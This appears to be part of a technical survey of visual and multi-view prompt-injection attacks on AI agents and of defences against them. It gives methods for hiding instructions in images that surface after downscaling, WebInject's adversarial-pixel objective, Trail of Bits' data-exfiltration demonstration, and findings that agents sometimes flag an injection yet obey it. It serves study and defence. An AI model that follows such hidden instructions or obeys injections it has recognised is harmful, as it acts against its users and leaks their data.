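Li and colleagues also asked 195 people to look at the modified interface. Of these, 186 answered a questionnaire about screenshots and nine used an app on their own phones. Nobody in either group noticed the faint text without prompting.

In the questionnaire, 88.7% of people reported nothing unusual at first. The rest mentioned things like a missing back button or an odd layout. After the researchers told them where to look, 37.1% still couldn't see the text, and another 21.5% could see it only after increasing the brightness or zooming in. The other 41% or so could apparently see it once they knew where it was, so for many people the text was easy to miss but not invisible. At six times magnification, 35.5% still couldn't see it.

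All nine people who used the app completed their task by hand. After the researchers pointed out where the text was, two of the nine could faintly see it.

Answering the questionnaire resembles reviewing an agent's saved screenshots. The image contains the text that misled the agent, but a reviewer who doesn't know where to look will probably miss it. However, a reviewer could see the decoy button on an ordinary monitor, even though the phone's camera hid it from the owner.

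### What the phone attack requires

The attacker in this study publishes the app, which is a much stronger position than posting a comment. A malicious publisher already controls what every button in the app does, including the one the user wanted. The decoy therefore helps the publisher only if tapping it does something the app couldn't do alone, such as recording the user's apparent consent.

The researchers counted an attack as successful when the agent tapped the decoy, a harmless button. They didn't test whether an agent would go on to make a payment or give away a password, so the 67.2% figure measures how often they could divert an agent, not how often a user would lose money or data. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemma 4 E4B is a lightweight model, so the rates for the strongest current agents could be quite different.

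*MIRAGE* (2026) studies a weaker attacker, who controls only the parts of a phone screen where users normally post content. It generates visible text that fits the surrounding interface. This attacker can't draw under the camera or choose the colour of text in somebody else's app, but if the app accepts picture uploads, they can choose the colours inside a picture. Brave's attack on Comet needed only faint lettering in an image.

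## Image resizing and conversion

The faint text in the attacks on Comet and on phone apps was already in the full-size screenshot, so a reviewer who enlarged the image might have found it. But an agent's software often changes a screenshot before the model reads it, usually by shrinking it. Shrinking can make small text unreadable, and an attacker can prepare an image whose words become readable only after the software shrinks it.

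### Why developers shrink screenshots

Larger images use more tokens, and providers limit the size of the images their models work on. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), the Claude 4.6 models were limited to 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. For Opus 4.7, the limits were 2,576 pixels and 3.75 million. An ordinary 1920 × 1080 screen has about 2.07 million pixels, which is too many for the Claude 4.6 models but not for Opus 4.7.

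Image size also affects where the agent clicks. The model gives coordinates for the image it received. If the provider's service has silently shrunk the screenshot, the developer's program applies those coordinates to the original, larger image and the click lands in the wrong place. Anthropic therefore tells developers to shrink screenshots themselves, and suggests 1280 × 720 as a starting point, or 1920 × 1080 for Opus 4.7.

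Earlier versions of Anthropic's computer-use tool shrank oversized screenshots on Anthropic's side. According to Anthropic, the current version rejects them, so the developer's program has to resize them first. This makes runs easier to review because the program can save the exact image it sends. With earlier versions, a developer's log might contain only the larger original.

Resizing makes some text unreadable even without an attacker. In an example from Anthropic, a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K screen (3840 × 2160) shrinks to about 5 pixels when the screenshot is resized to 1280 × 720. The "no returns" sticker on the lamp could become unreadable in the same way, and so could an attacker's sentence in small type. The zoom function can recover either, so a complete log has to include the zoomed images as well as the ordinary screenshots.

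### How resampling works

*Resampling* means calculating the pixels of a new image from the pixels of the old one. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, describe the common methods with a single formula. Suppose a program shrinks a row of *n* pixels, *s*, to a row of *n′* pixels, *d*. The shrink factor is β = *n*/*n′*, and each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones:

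*d*ₚ = Σᵤ *w*(*p*β − *u*) *s*(*u*).

The function *w*, called the *kernel*, gives each old pixel *u* a weight that depends on its distance from the sampling point *p*β. The kernel's width, σ, is the number of old pixels it covers. The program shrinks the image horizontally and then vertically. The methods differ in their kernels:

- **Nearest neighbour** copies the closest old pixel and ignores the others (σ = 1).
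- **Bilinear** resampling averages the two closest pixels in each direction, with more weight on the closer one (σ = 2).
- **Lanczos** resampling covers more pixels, with weights *w*(*x*) = sinc(*x*) · sinc(*x*/*a*) for |*x*| < *a* and zero beyond that. Here sinc(*x*) = sin(π*x*)/(π*x*), and *a* is usually 3 or 4. Some of the weights are negative, which helps to keep edges sharp.
- **Area** resampling gives equal weight to every pixel in the patch that the new pixel replaces (σ = β).

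If *r* is the share of old pixels that affect the result, and *h* and *v* stand for the horizontal and vertical directions, then

*r* ≤ (σₕσᵥ)/(βₕβᵥ).

Take an image that a program shrinks fourfold in each direction by nearest neighbour. The formula gives *r* ≤ (1 × 1)/(4 × 4) = 1/16. Each new pixel replaces a block of 16 old ones, but the program copies only one of them, and the other 15 have no effect on the result. Here is one such block, where 255 is white and 0 is black:

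```
255 255 255 255
255 255 255 255
255 255   0 255
255 255 255 255
```

Suppose the sampling point is at the centre of the block, nearest neighbour copies the pixel in the third row and third column, and everything around the block is white. The new pixel then depends on the method:

| Method | Old pixels used | New pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 0 (black) |
| Bilinear, σ = 2 | 4 | 191 (light grey) |
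| Area | 16 | 239 (nearly white) |
| Lanczos, *a* = 3, kernel widened fourfold | up to 576 | about 240 (nearly white) |

An attacker who knows which pixels nearest-neighbour resizing copies can make the resized image completely different by changing one pixel in 16 of the original. In a 1920 × 1080 image, that is at most 129,600 of about 2.07 million pixels.

A developer can't tell from a resizing method's name how many pixels it uses. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the bilinear kernel two pixels wide however much they shrank the image. The Pillow image library widened its bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels in proportion to the shrink factor, so they covered the whole image.

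Anthropic compared several common resizing methods, found no difference in its tests and told developers to use whichever was convenient. Its sample code uses Pillow's Lanczos method, which is one of the safer choices. A developer who followed this advice and switched to a method with a narrow, fixed kernel could lose that protection, and a click accuracy test might not show any change.

### Hiding one image inside another

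Xiao and colleagues introduced image-scaling attacks in 2019, and Quiring and colleagues worked out why they succeed. The attacker starts with an innocent image *S* and a target image *T*, and looks for the smallest change Δ that turns the shrunken copy into *T*:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(*S* + Δ) − *T*‖∞ ≤ ε.

The first expression keeps the large image close to the original, and the second requires every pixel of the shrunken image to be within ε of the target. In one example, a photograph of a cat becomes a photograph of a dog when TensorFlow shrinks it.

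Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people to identify what they saw in the large images. In attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow, most people missed the hidden picture when the shrink factor was above 5. Against Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, the attacker had to change so many pixels that people always noticed. Area resampling also gave strong protection. For developers who need another method, they proposed replacing each pixel the resampler uses with the median of the neighbouring pixels it doesn't use.

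*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* later tested such defences in complete systems and reported that most of them fail if the attacker also exploits weaknesses in the model that reads the shrunken image. Detection looked more promising in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023), whose methods reliably detected attacks that replaced the whole shrunken image, even when the attacker knew about the detector.

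Those attacks mostly aimed to make a classifier mistake one object for another. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits used the same weakness to deliver written instructions to language models. Its researchers first sent each product test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and worked out the resizing method from the distortions. They then prepared images with large dark areas. When the product shrank these images, the dark background turned red and revealed black lettering.

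In the main demonstration, a user gave one of these images to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The assistant had access to the user's accounts through Zapier, a service that connects applications. It followed the hidden instructions and emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The theft also depended on a setting in the default Zapier configuration the researchers applied, which approved every Zapier action without asking the user.

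Trail of Bits also demonstrated image-scaling attacks on Gemini's website and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the agent product Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received the shrunken one, so even a careful user would have checked the wrong image. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users exactly what the model receives. It considers a confirmation step before sensitive actions more important than either. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the abstract of a Black Hat Europe talk on the same attack, lists dithering and audio conversion as other preprocessing steps attackers could use.

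These demonstrations used uploaded images, which are easier to attack than screenshots because the attacker decides which pixels enter the resizer. In a screenshot, the attacker's picture is only part of the screen, and the browser may already have resized it to fit the page. If the agent's software then shrinks the screenshot by copying every fourth pixel, scrolling the page by one pixel changes which parts of the picture are copied, so an attack aimed at individual pixels could easily fail.

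### Words that emerge from a texture

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tested a method that depends less on individual pixels. An image generator draws a short phrase into a busy scene, such as a woven basket or a snowy forest, so that broad light and dark patches form the letters. At full size, the fine texture distracts from the letters. Shrinking the image averages out the texture and leaves the letters. Zhao, Ji and colleagues call this effect scale-induced semantic shift (SISS).

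The researchers used a second model, Qwen2.5-VL, to check whether the words in each image were readable before and after shrinking. They kept the images whose words were readable only after shrinking, trained the generator further on those, and repeated the process. They then tested 300 finished images on four commercial models that had not been used in the selection.

Each model had to describe an image and report any text in it, once at 512 × 512 pixels and once after Lanczos resampling had shrunk it to 64 × 64. Let *b*₅₁₂ and *b*₆₄ be 1 if the model recovered the hidden phrase at that size and 0 if it didn't. The attack succeeded only if

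*b*₅₁₂ = 0 and *b*₆₄ = 1.

A judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the model's description with the hidden phrase without seeing the image. This definition excludes images whose words the model could read all along. It doesn't test whether a person could read the words at full size, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that they were invisible.

The average success rate was 58.75%, with rates from 54.33% for Gemini 3 Flash to 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus. An existing generator that embeds patterns in natural scenes reached 41.08%. The rates fell steeply when the researchers shrank the same images less. The average was 17.68% at 128 pixels, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still at 30.7%. The average was 6.85% at 224 pixels and 5.60% at 336.

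Here are those tests beside the resizing that Anthropic describes for real screenshots:

| Resizing | Shrink factor per side | SISS success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test image, 512 to 64 pixels | 8 | 58.75% |
| Test image, 512 to 128 pixels | 4 | 17.68% |
| 4K screen to 1280 × 720 | 3 | not tested |
| Test image, 512 to 224 pixels | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| Test image, 512 to 336 pixels | 1.5 | 5.60% |
| 1920 × 1080 screen to 1280 × 720 | 1.5 | not tested |
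| 4K screen to the limit for Opus 4.7 | 1.5 | not tested |

An agent on an ordinary screen shrinks its screenshots about as much as in the test with the lowest success rate. Even reducing a 4K screenshot to 1280 × 720, a threefold reduction, falls between the second and third tests. The 58.75% figure therefore describes much heavier shrinking than these agents use. However, the training images were selected for the 64-pixel test and never optimised for milder shrinking. An attacker who optimised an image for a threefold reduction might do better than the table suggests.

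Zhao and colleagues also tested two agents on a web page containing the images, shown in a 1920 × 1080 browser window. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden phrase in 67.67% of cases and GPT-4o in 30.33%, compared with 37.33% and 12.67% in the baseline condition. But the agents took an action that served the attacker in only 4.00% and 3.67% of cases, compared with 2.33% and 1.67% at baseline. If each condition used all 300 images, that is five more cases than baseline for Gemini 3 Flash and six more for GPT-4o.

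The task was also unusually favourable to the attacker because it told the agent to inspect the image for hidden text, identify that text and then use the controls on the page. An agent booking a flight has no such reason to study a photograph of a basket. The experiment shows that this kind of image can influence an agent, but it rarely did so even when the user had asked the agent to look for the hidden words.

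### Chameleon's higher figure

Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, report a much higher success rate of 84.5% for another scaling attack. Their program starts with small random changes to a large image, sends it to the model and scores the response. The score is

*R* = 10*s* − 0.5*d* − 0.2(1 − *c*),

where *s* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't, *d* measures how much the image has changed, and *c* is the model's confidence in its answer. The program then adjusts the image to raise the score and tries again, up to 50 times.

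The 84.5% figure comes from the paper's abstract. The results section reports 87% for one search method and 91% for another, each over 100 trials. All the trials used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the dataset contained only 20 images.

These figures should not be compared with the SISS results, mainly because the two studies define a successful attack differently. Zhao and colleagues required the model to recover a particular phrase from the small image and miss it in the large one. Zeeshan and Satti's definition also allowed an attack to succeed by achieving another "adversarial goal", and they give the same 87% and 91% as the rate at which the model produced unintended classifications or responses. An image that made the model reject a document it should have approved could therefore count, even if the model never read an instruction in the image.

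Chameleon's definition also doesn't require the full-size image to leave the model unaffected, so some of the changes might have misled the model even without shrinking. Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible based on a numerical measure of image difference, not a test with people. The largest difference they recorded corresponds to about 56 levels on the 255-level brightness scale.

### Reading the image at several sizes

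Blurring, compressing or resizing the image differently barely changed how often attacks succeeded in a separate test by Zhao and colleagues. On 100 images, attacks succeeded 68% of the time without any defence, and between 67% and 69% of the time with area resampling, a median filter, JPEG compression or a Gaussian blur. Covering random parts of the image left the rate at 68%.

Area resampling works against the older attacks because it stops a few pixels from controlling the result. But SISS images carry their words in large patches, which survive averaging over all the pixels. Blurring removes the fine texture that hid the letters.

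The paper's own defence, ScaleGuard, checks directly for the change in meaning. A model reads the text in the 512-pixel image and in nine smaller copies, made by three resampling methods at 256, 128 and 64 pixels. If words missing from the large image appear consistently in the small ones, ScaleGuard rejects the image. This check is sensible because ordinary text gets harder to read as it shrinks.

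On 70 fixed attack images, ScaleGuard cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. The researchers then gave the attacker access to the detector, retrained the image generator for one round on eight images that had got past ScaleGuard, and tested it on 40 new ones. ScaleGuard still cut the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%, but it rejected only 27.5% of the attack images, down from 40.0%. A real attacker could adapt for more than one round.

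These rates depend heavily on the judge. The main judge counted partial recovery of the hidden phrase as a success. Under a stricter judge that required an exact match, the fixed attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time without a defence and 5.7% with one. The adaptive attacks succeeded 17.5% and 7.5% of the time, but that drop could be due to chance because only seven of them succeeded without a defence.

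ScaleGuard rejected none of the 110 harmless images in the two tests, but its false-positive rate could still be about 2%, which would be a nuisance for an agent that takes dozens of screenshots per task. ScaleGuard also has to read every image ten times, which adds computation, and developers often shrink screenshots to reduce computation.

### WebInject and the colours of a screenshot

The image of a page can change in colour as well as size before it reaches the model. A computer may adjust colours for its monitor using an *ICC profile*, a file that describes how that type of monitor displays colour. In the *WebInject* experiments (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), the screenshots contained the adjusted colours, so their pixel values differed from those the browser had calculated.

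An attacker may try to control a model with small changes to many pixels instead of words. Such changes often depend on precise pixel values, so a slight shift in colour can ruin them. Earlier researchers had optimised changes for the screenshot itself, which a website's owner can't edit. When Wang and colleagues added such changes to the page instead, the attack never worked on any of the five models they tested.

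The colour conversion had defeated the attack, apparently without anyone intending it as a defence. WebInject gets around this by including the conversion in the calculation. Let *I* be the page's original pixels, δ the attacker's changes, *M* the colour conversion and *r* the resizing. For a user request *p* and a history of earlier actions *H*, the attacker looks for the δ that makes the target action *a*\* most likely:

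minimise Σ −log *P*(*a*\* | *p*, *r*(*M*(*I* + δ)), *H*) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The sum covers the requests, monitors and histories that the attacker expects. The constraint limits how much any colour value can change, and the main experiments set this limit, ε, to 16 levels out of 255.

Such problems are usually solved by working out, for each pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would help. Neither the conversion nor the usual resizing code allows this calculation, so Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate each monitor's conversion, using 16,240 pairs of before-and-after images, and replaced the resizer with a version that does allow it. They then adjusted δ over 2,500 rounds, trimming it to the limit each time. On the finished page, a script adds the changes to the displayed pixels, and the original buttons stay on top as transparent elements so that the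 page still works.

The target action was usually a click at a random point on the screen, and an attempt counted as a success only if the model gave exactly that action. Averaged over ten sets of real and synthetic pages, WebInject succeeded between 96.3% and 97.5% of the time, depending on the model. The best of the pop-ups with written instructions reached 34.5% on Llama 3.2 and no more than 14.7% on the other four models. In the example Wang and colleagues give, rewording the user's request lowered WebInject's success rate on one set of pages only from 98.8% to 95.7%.

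These rates apply to an attacker who controls the page's source code, as WebInject requires, and can predict roughly what the user will ask and which monitor the computer uses. One set of changes to the page can cover several monitors, but the success rate is slightly lower.

Most importantly, the attacker needs white-box access to the model, as with Johnson and colleagues' optimised strings. All five models tested were small and open, including a version of UI-TARS, and Wang and colleagues lacked the computing power to test whether the attack transfers to closed models. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence about agents built on Claude or GPT.

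Running the agent on different equipment could also disrupt the attack. Anthropic describes a setup where the agent works on a virtual display with no physical monitor, so the colours may not change as the attacker expected. This helps only until the attacker learns about the setup and repeats the calculation for it.

A WebInject attack leaves less evidence for a reviewer than a SISS image does. If the log includes the shrunken screenshot, a reviewer may be able to read the phrase hidden in a SISS image. With WebInject, even the exact image that the model received would show an ordinary page, and the log would record a click in an odd place with no text to explain it. The page's source is more useful to a reviewer because it contains the script that redraws the page. Wang and colleagues suggest searching for such code as a possible defence.

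## The same attack in different views

The same sentence can reach a model as plain text, the name of a button or text in an image, and the form may affect whether the model follows it. Measuring that effect requires an experiment that changes the view but keeps the attack the same. Searching an observation for the marker sentences isn't enough.

Many published attacks are unsuitable for comparing views because they put different content in each one. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for injection detectors, lists which observations each attack changes. One pop-up attack shows a message on the screen and adds supporting text to the accessibility tree, so an agent that reads the tree receives text that an agent using only screenshots doesn't. WebInject changes both the HTML and the screenshot, but only the pixels influence what the agent does.

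### Real injections in four views

Khodayari and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind on injections from real websites. They sampled 100 differently worded injections from their collection, each with a page it came from. They gave 13 models each page in four forms and asked for a summary, which made 5,200 runs. The four forms were: plain text from Beautiful Soup, HTML, a Playwright snapshot, and the raw server response, which includes the HTTP headers as well as the HTML. They read every answer and counted an injection as followed if the model obeyed it instead of summarising the page.

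The last column here leaves out the runs in which the model failed to produce a usable answer:

| View | Followed | Failed runs | Followed, without failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Playwright snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The results also varied with the size of the model:

| Models | Followed, plain text | Followed, all views | Pointed out the injection |
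|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3 models, up to 8 billion parameters) | 8.0% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium (5 models) | 2.4% to 3.4% | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large (3 models, 70 billion or more) | 2.4% to 3.4% | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed (2 models, including GPT-5.4) | 2.4% to 3.4% | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Together, the two tables show a sharper contrast than either alone. The percentages imply 81 successful injections, 51 of them in plain text. Of the other 30, 26 came from the three small models. The ten larger models therefore followed about 27 injections in 1,000 plain-text runs, but only about 4 in 3,000 runs with the other views.

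### Does markup explain the difference?

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to markup, which can show a model that a sentence was hidden.

The failed runs don't undermine this explanation much. They happened because HTML and raw responses were too long for some models. Small models are the most sensitive to length and the easiest to mislead, so the failures may have lowered the HTML rate. But if every failed HTML run had finished and the models had followed 8% of those injections, as the small models did in plain text, the HTML rate would be about 2.7%, still below 3.9%.

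Missing text is a bigger problem for the comparison. Beautiful Soup drops headers, comments and JSON-LD, where most of the injections in the survey were, so some of the 100 were probably absent from the plain text, though the published results don't show how many. The missing text can't explain why models obeyed more often in plain text than in HTML, since the HTML includes everything in the plain text. It could explain part of the snapshot's low rate, because Playwright omits much of the same material.

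Models followed injections as rarely in snapshots as in HTML, even though snapshots are much shorter. The low rate in HTML may therefore not be due to length, although an injection is a smaller part of a long page than of a short text.

The snapshot result doesn't fit the markup explanation perfectly either, because a snapshot doesn't show that a sentence is white on white. But it puts a role, such as "paragraph" or "link", before each piece of text, which may be enough to make the text look like page content rather than a message to the model. The raw response is also hard to explain by markup alone, since it contains the same HTML, but models followed only two or three injections in it, compared with about 14 in the HTML.

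Plain text therefore seems to make these injections more effective, but the experiment doesn't show why. The injections were also crude. In the survey, 99% told the model directly to drop its task, and the most common one asked for random numbers. Plain text might help much less with an injection written to look like a shop's delivery terms, since that would look like page content in any view.

### An injection that appears in every view

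*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of missing text by using only injections that appear in every view. Its benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of pages, with each page provided as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. The two pages in a pair are identical except that one contains an injection. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, the maker of Comet. The company could therefore use pages that a deployed browser agent had read, but it also has a commercial interest in the results.

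For 32,187 of the pairs, the researchers worked as follows:

1. They collected pages that the agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026 and that either a classifier had flagged or one of 25 text patterns had matched.
2. Three models voted twice each on whether a page contained a real injection. The researchers kept pages with at least four votes out of six.
3. A model rewrote the page around the injection with invented names and text, to protect privacy.
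4. The researchers inserted the original injection into the rewritten page and kept a copy without it.
5. They converted both pages into the other three views. Another model checked that the injection appeared in all four views and that the copy looked harmless in all four. If the pair failed, they moved the injection and tried again, and they discarded the pair after three failures.

The remaining 6,488 pairs use injections from an earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe.

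The benchmark can't measure what conversion removes, because the fifth step moves or discards injections that conversion would remove, such as an HTML comment that never reaches a screenshot. The step eliminated 14,531 of the 48,092 pages (30%) based on the agent's reading, but this figure doesn't measure conversion losses. It includes pairs whose harmless copy failed the check and excludes injections that passed after the researchers moved them.

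The check may also have missed some mistakes. About 3,250 pairs have labels for places that a screenshot doesn't normally show, including 246 HTML comments and 712 data attributes. The labels might describe where an injection was before the researchers moved it, or the model that checked the views might have been wrong.

### Detecting the same injection in each view

The first test was detection. Sixteen models received one view of a page at a time, with a prompt asking whether it contained an injection. The table gives *F1* scores for some of them. F1 combines *recall*, the share of attack pages that a detector flags, with *precision*, the share of flagged pages that really contain an attack:

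F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect score is 100. The last column gives the false-positive rate across the three text views.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Tree | Screenshot | False positives, text views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 91.3 | 91.6 | not tested | 14% to 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.7 | not tested | 19% to 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.7 | not tested | 18% to 23% |
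| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 87.4 | not tested | 21% to 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 84.9 | 84.4 | not tested | 4% to 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80.0 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 26% to 46% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.0 | 71.8 | 78.4 | 37.5 | 29% to 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 64.8 | 67% to 71% |

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the sixteen detectors in all three text views, but the order below it changed. GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML but lost to it on Markdown and the tree. The HTML and Markdown rankings were still similar overall. Their rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.79, which means the two rankings agreed on which detector was better in about nine out of ten pairs.

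The view made more difference to some attacks than to others. On Markdown, recall dropped by about 4 points for injections that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for subtler kinds, such as those that gave the model a new role or offered it a tool. This fits the idea that markup helps a model judge doubtful text. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues cut off Markdown pages at 40,000 characters, so some injections near the end of long pages may have been missing.

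The three models that also read text all did worse on screenshots, but the size of the drop varied widely. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy and false-positive rate imply that its recall fell from about 90% on the tree to about 25% on screenshots. Flash-Lite's fell only from about 90% to 83%. These are all small, cheap models, and the researchers didn't test the strongest ones on screenshots. They also used the same detection prompt for every view, although it was written for HTML. It tells the model to look for things like comments and hidden form fields, which a screenshot can't show.

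### Combining the views

Checking several views catches more attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, had a recall of 73.70% in its best single view. Its recall rose to 87.68% when an attack counted as detected if the model flagged *any* of the three text views. DeepSeek V3.1's recall rose by 9.38 percentage points under the same rule.

The combined detector also flags every harmless page that any of its parts flags. GPT-OSS flagged 30% of harmless pages when they were shown as HTML, 15% as Markdown and 35% as trees, so the combination must flag at least 35%. If the errors were independent, it would flag about 61%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues don't report the combined rate, so the higher recall doesn't show that three views are better than a single view with a detector that flags pages more readily.

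The gain also does not show that the views contained different evidence, since all of them contained the injection. Any change to the input can change a borderline answer. A fairer comparison would be to give the model one view with three differently worded prompts and check whether recall rises as much.

### Models that recognise an injection and follow it

Fifteen of the models also worked as agents on the attack pages, which they received as Markdown. A judge model found 11,035 cases in which an agent followed an injection. In 8,182 of them (74%), the same model had flagged the same page in the detection test. The published scores imply that these models flagged roughly 78% of attack pages on average, so they flagged the pages whose injections they followed almost as often as attack pages in general.

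GPT-6 Astra both flagged and followed the injection on 1.6% of pages, GPT-5.5 on 2.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.7%. The judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction as following it, including a change of tone or format. The agent also had instructions to complete every step itself without asking for confirmation. In a stricter test, where the attacker's whole goal had to succeed, the original injections worked on Sonnet 5 only 2.05% of the time.

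Khodayari and colleagues saw the same thing on a smaller scale. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction and obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German. So a view that makes injections easier to detect may not make an agent safer unless separate software acts on the detection.

### A small trained detector

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also trained two detectors of 0.8 billion parameters each, called BrowseSafe-Guard. One reads text and the other reads screenshots. Let *x*⁺ be a page with an injection, *x*⁻ the same page without it, and *f* the detector's score. Training minimises

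L = ½[BCE(*f*(*x*⁺), 1) + BCE(*f*(*x*⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻)).

BCE (binary cross-entropy) penalises wrong classifications. The last term, weighted by λ, penalises the detector unless it scores the attacked page higher than its copy by about *m*. The detector can't do well just by learning that attacks are more common on certain kinds of site, because both pages in a pair come from the same site.

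The text detector reached an F1 of 98.3 on HTML, 93.3 on Markdown and 93.0 on trees, and the detector trained for screenshots reached 93.3. False-positive rates ranged from 1.4% on HTML to 7.4% on Markdown. The screenshot detector did about as well as the text detector did on Markdown and trees, which suggests that the collapse of GPT-5.4 nano had more to do with the model than with the view.

Another possible explanation for the much higher score on HTML is that the detector learned to recognise traces of the insertion in the markup, since every attack page has an insertion and no control page does. Inserting a harmless sentence into the control pages in the same way would test this.

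### Attacks that adapt

BrowseSafe-Adapt, from the same paper, starts with an injection from the benchmark and runs an agent on the page. If the attack fails, one model analyses why and another rewrites the injection, for up to 64 attempts. The researchers tested it on 1,024 tasks:

| Agent's model | Original injection | Best of up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
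| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

Many of these successes only changed the agent's answer. When the attacker needed the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, the success rate fell to 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5. The attacker could also read the agent's responses and try again on the same task, which few real attackers can do.

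Putting BrowseSafe-Guard in front of Flash-Lite helped only a little against adaptive attacks. The detector blocked 94.53% of pages with the original injections, but adaptive attacks still succeeded on 84.18% of tasks, down from 93.55%. The detector also blocked some harmless pages, and the agent's completion rate without an attack fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

These results show why comparing views using fixed attacks can mislead. Nearly all of the original injections failed on every agent, but an attacker who knew the view could rewrite them to suit it. The results don't show which view is hardest to attack, because the agents in these tests read only Markdown.

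### Adding a screenshot to the tree

*BrowseSafe++* tested each view on its own. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of giving an agent a second view. TRAP puts injections into copies of six popular sites and counts an attack as successful if the agent clicks the injected button or link. With agents that read only the accessibility tree, attack success rates across the whole benchmark ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

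To justify using only the tree, the researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the calendar site with and without a screenshot:

| Observation | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 9 of 104 (8.7%) | 12.5% |
| Tree and screenshot | 11 of 105 (10.5%) | 8.6% |

They report no significant difference, which is correct, but the sample is too small to show that the screenshot has no effect. The difference *d* is 1.8 points, and its standard error is

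√(0.087 × 0.913/104 + 0.105 × 0.895/105) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 points.

The 95% interval is *d* ± 1.96 × 4.1, or about −6 to +10 points. The data are therefore compatible with the screenshot either preventing most of the successful attacks or doubling them.

The experiment also didn't test an agent that saw only a screenshot. Both agents received the injection through the tree, so the comparison tests whether an extra view helps an agent resist, not whether a screenshot alone is safer than a tree.

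In another TRAP experiment, Korgul and colleagues put 35 injections into an email site, once with a button to click and once with a link. This smaller change had a much larger effect. The button versions succeeded 46% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-OSS-120B and 66% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 6% to 9% for the link versions. The accessibility tree identifies buttons and a plain-text extractor doesn't, so structure could be making the attack more effective here, though TRAP didn't test that directly.

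### Screen-control and browser agents

Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, compared two kinds of agent on copies of five sites, with malicious instructions in visible pop-ups, chat messages and emails. The first kind worked from screenshots in Anthropic's computer-use software. The second used the Browser Use library, which gives the model page structure as well as images. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in both, and these are the attack success rates:

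| Site | Screen-control agent | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.7% | 100% |
| Booking | 36.7% | 98.3% |
| BBC | 16.7% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 46.2% | 16.7% |
| Email | 37.2% | 36.7% |

The two agents faced different attacks, so the first three rows are weaker evidence for screenshots than they look. The screen-control agent's 219 test cases involved actions such as uploading local files or running commands, while the browser agent's 87 involved a Google Drive account. Anthropic's software also included a defence against injections that the browser agent lacked, and Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to such defences. The order reversed on Messenger, but that row has only 13 cases for one agent and 10 for the other.

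The user's request also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task 96.67% of the time when it had to reply to emails, but 16.67% of the time when it had to summarise them. Khodayari and colleagues used only summarisation requests, so their low rates may be weak evidence about agents that send messages or buy things.

### Results in system cards

Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to report how it did in safety tests. Some cards divide injection results by *surface*, the kind of environment the agent works in. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, has separate sections on coding, computer use and browser use.

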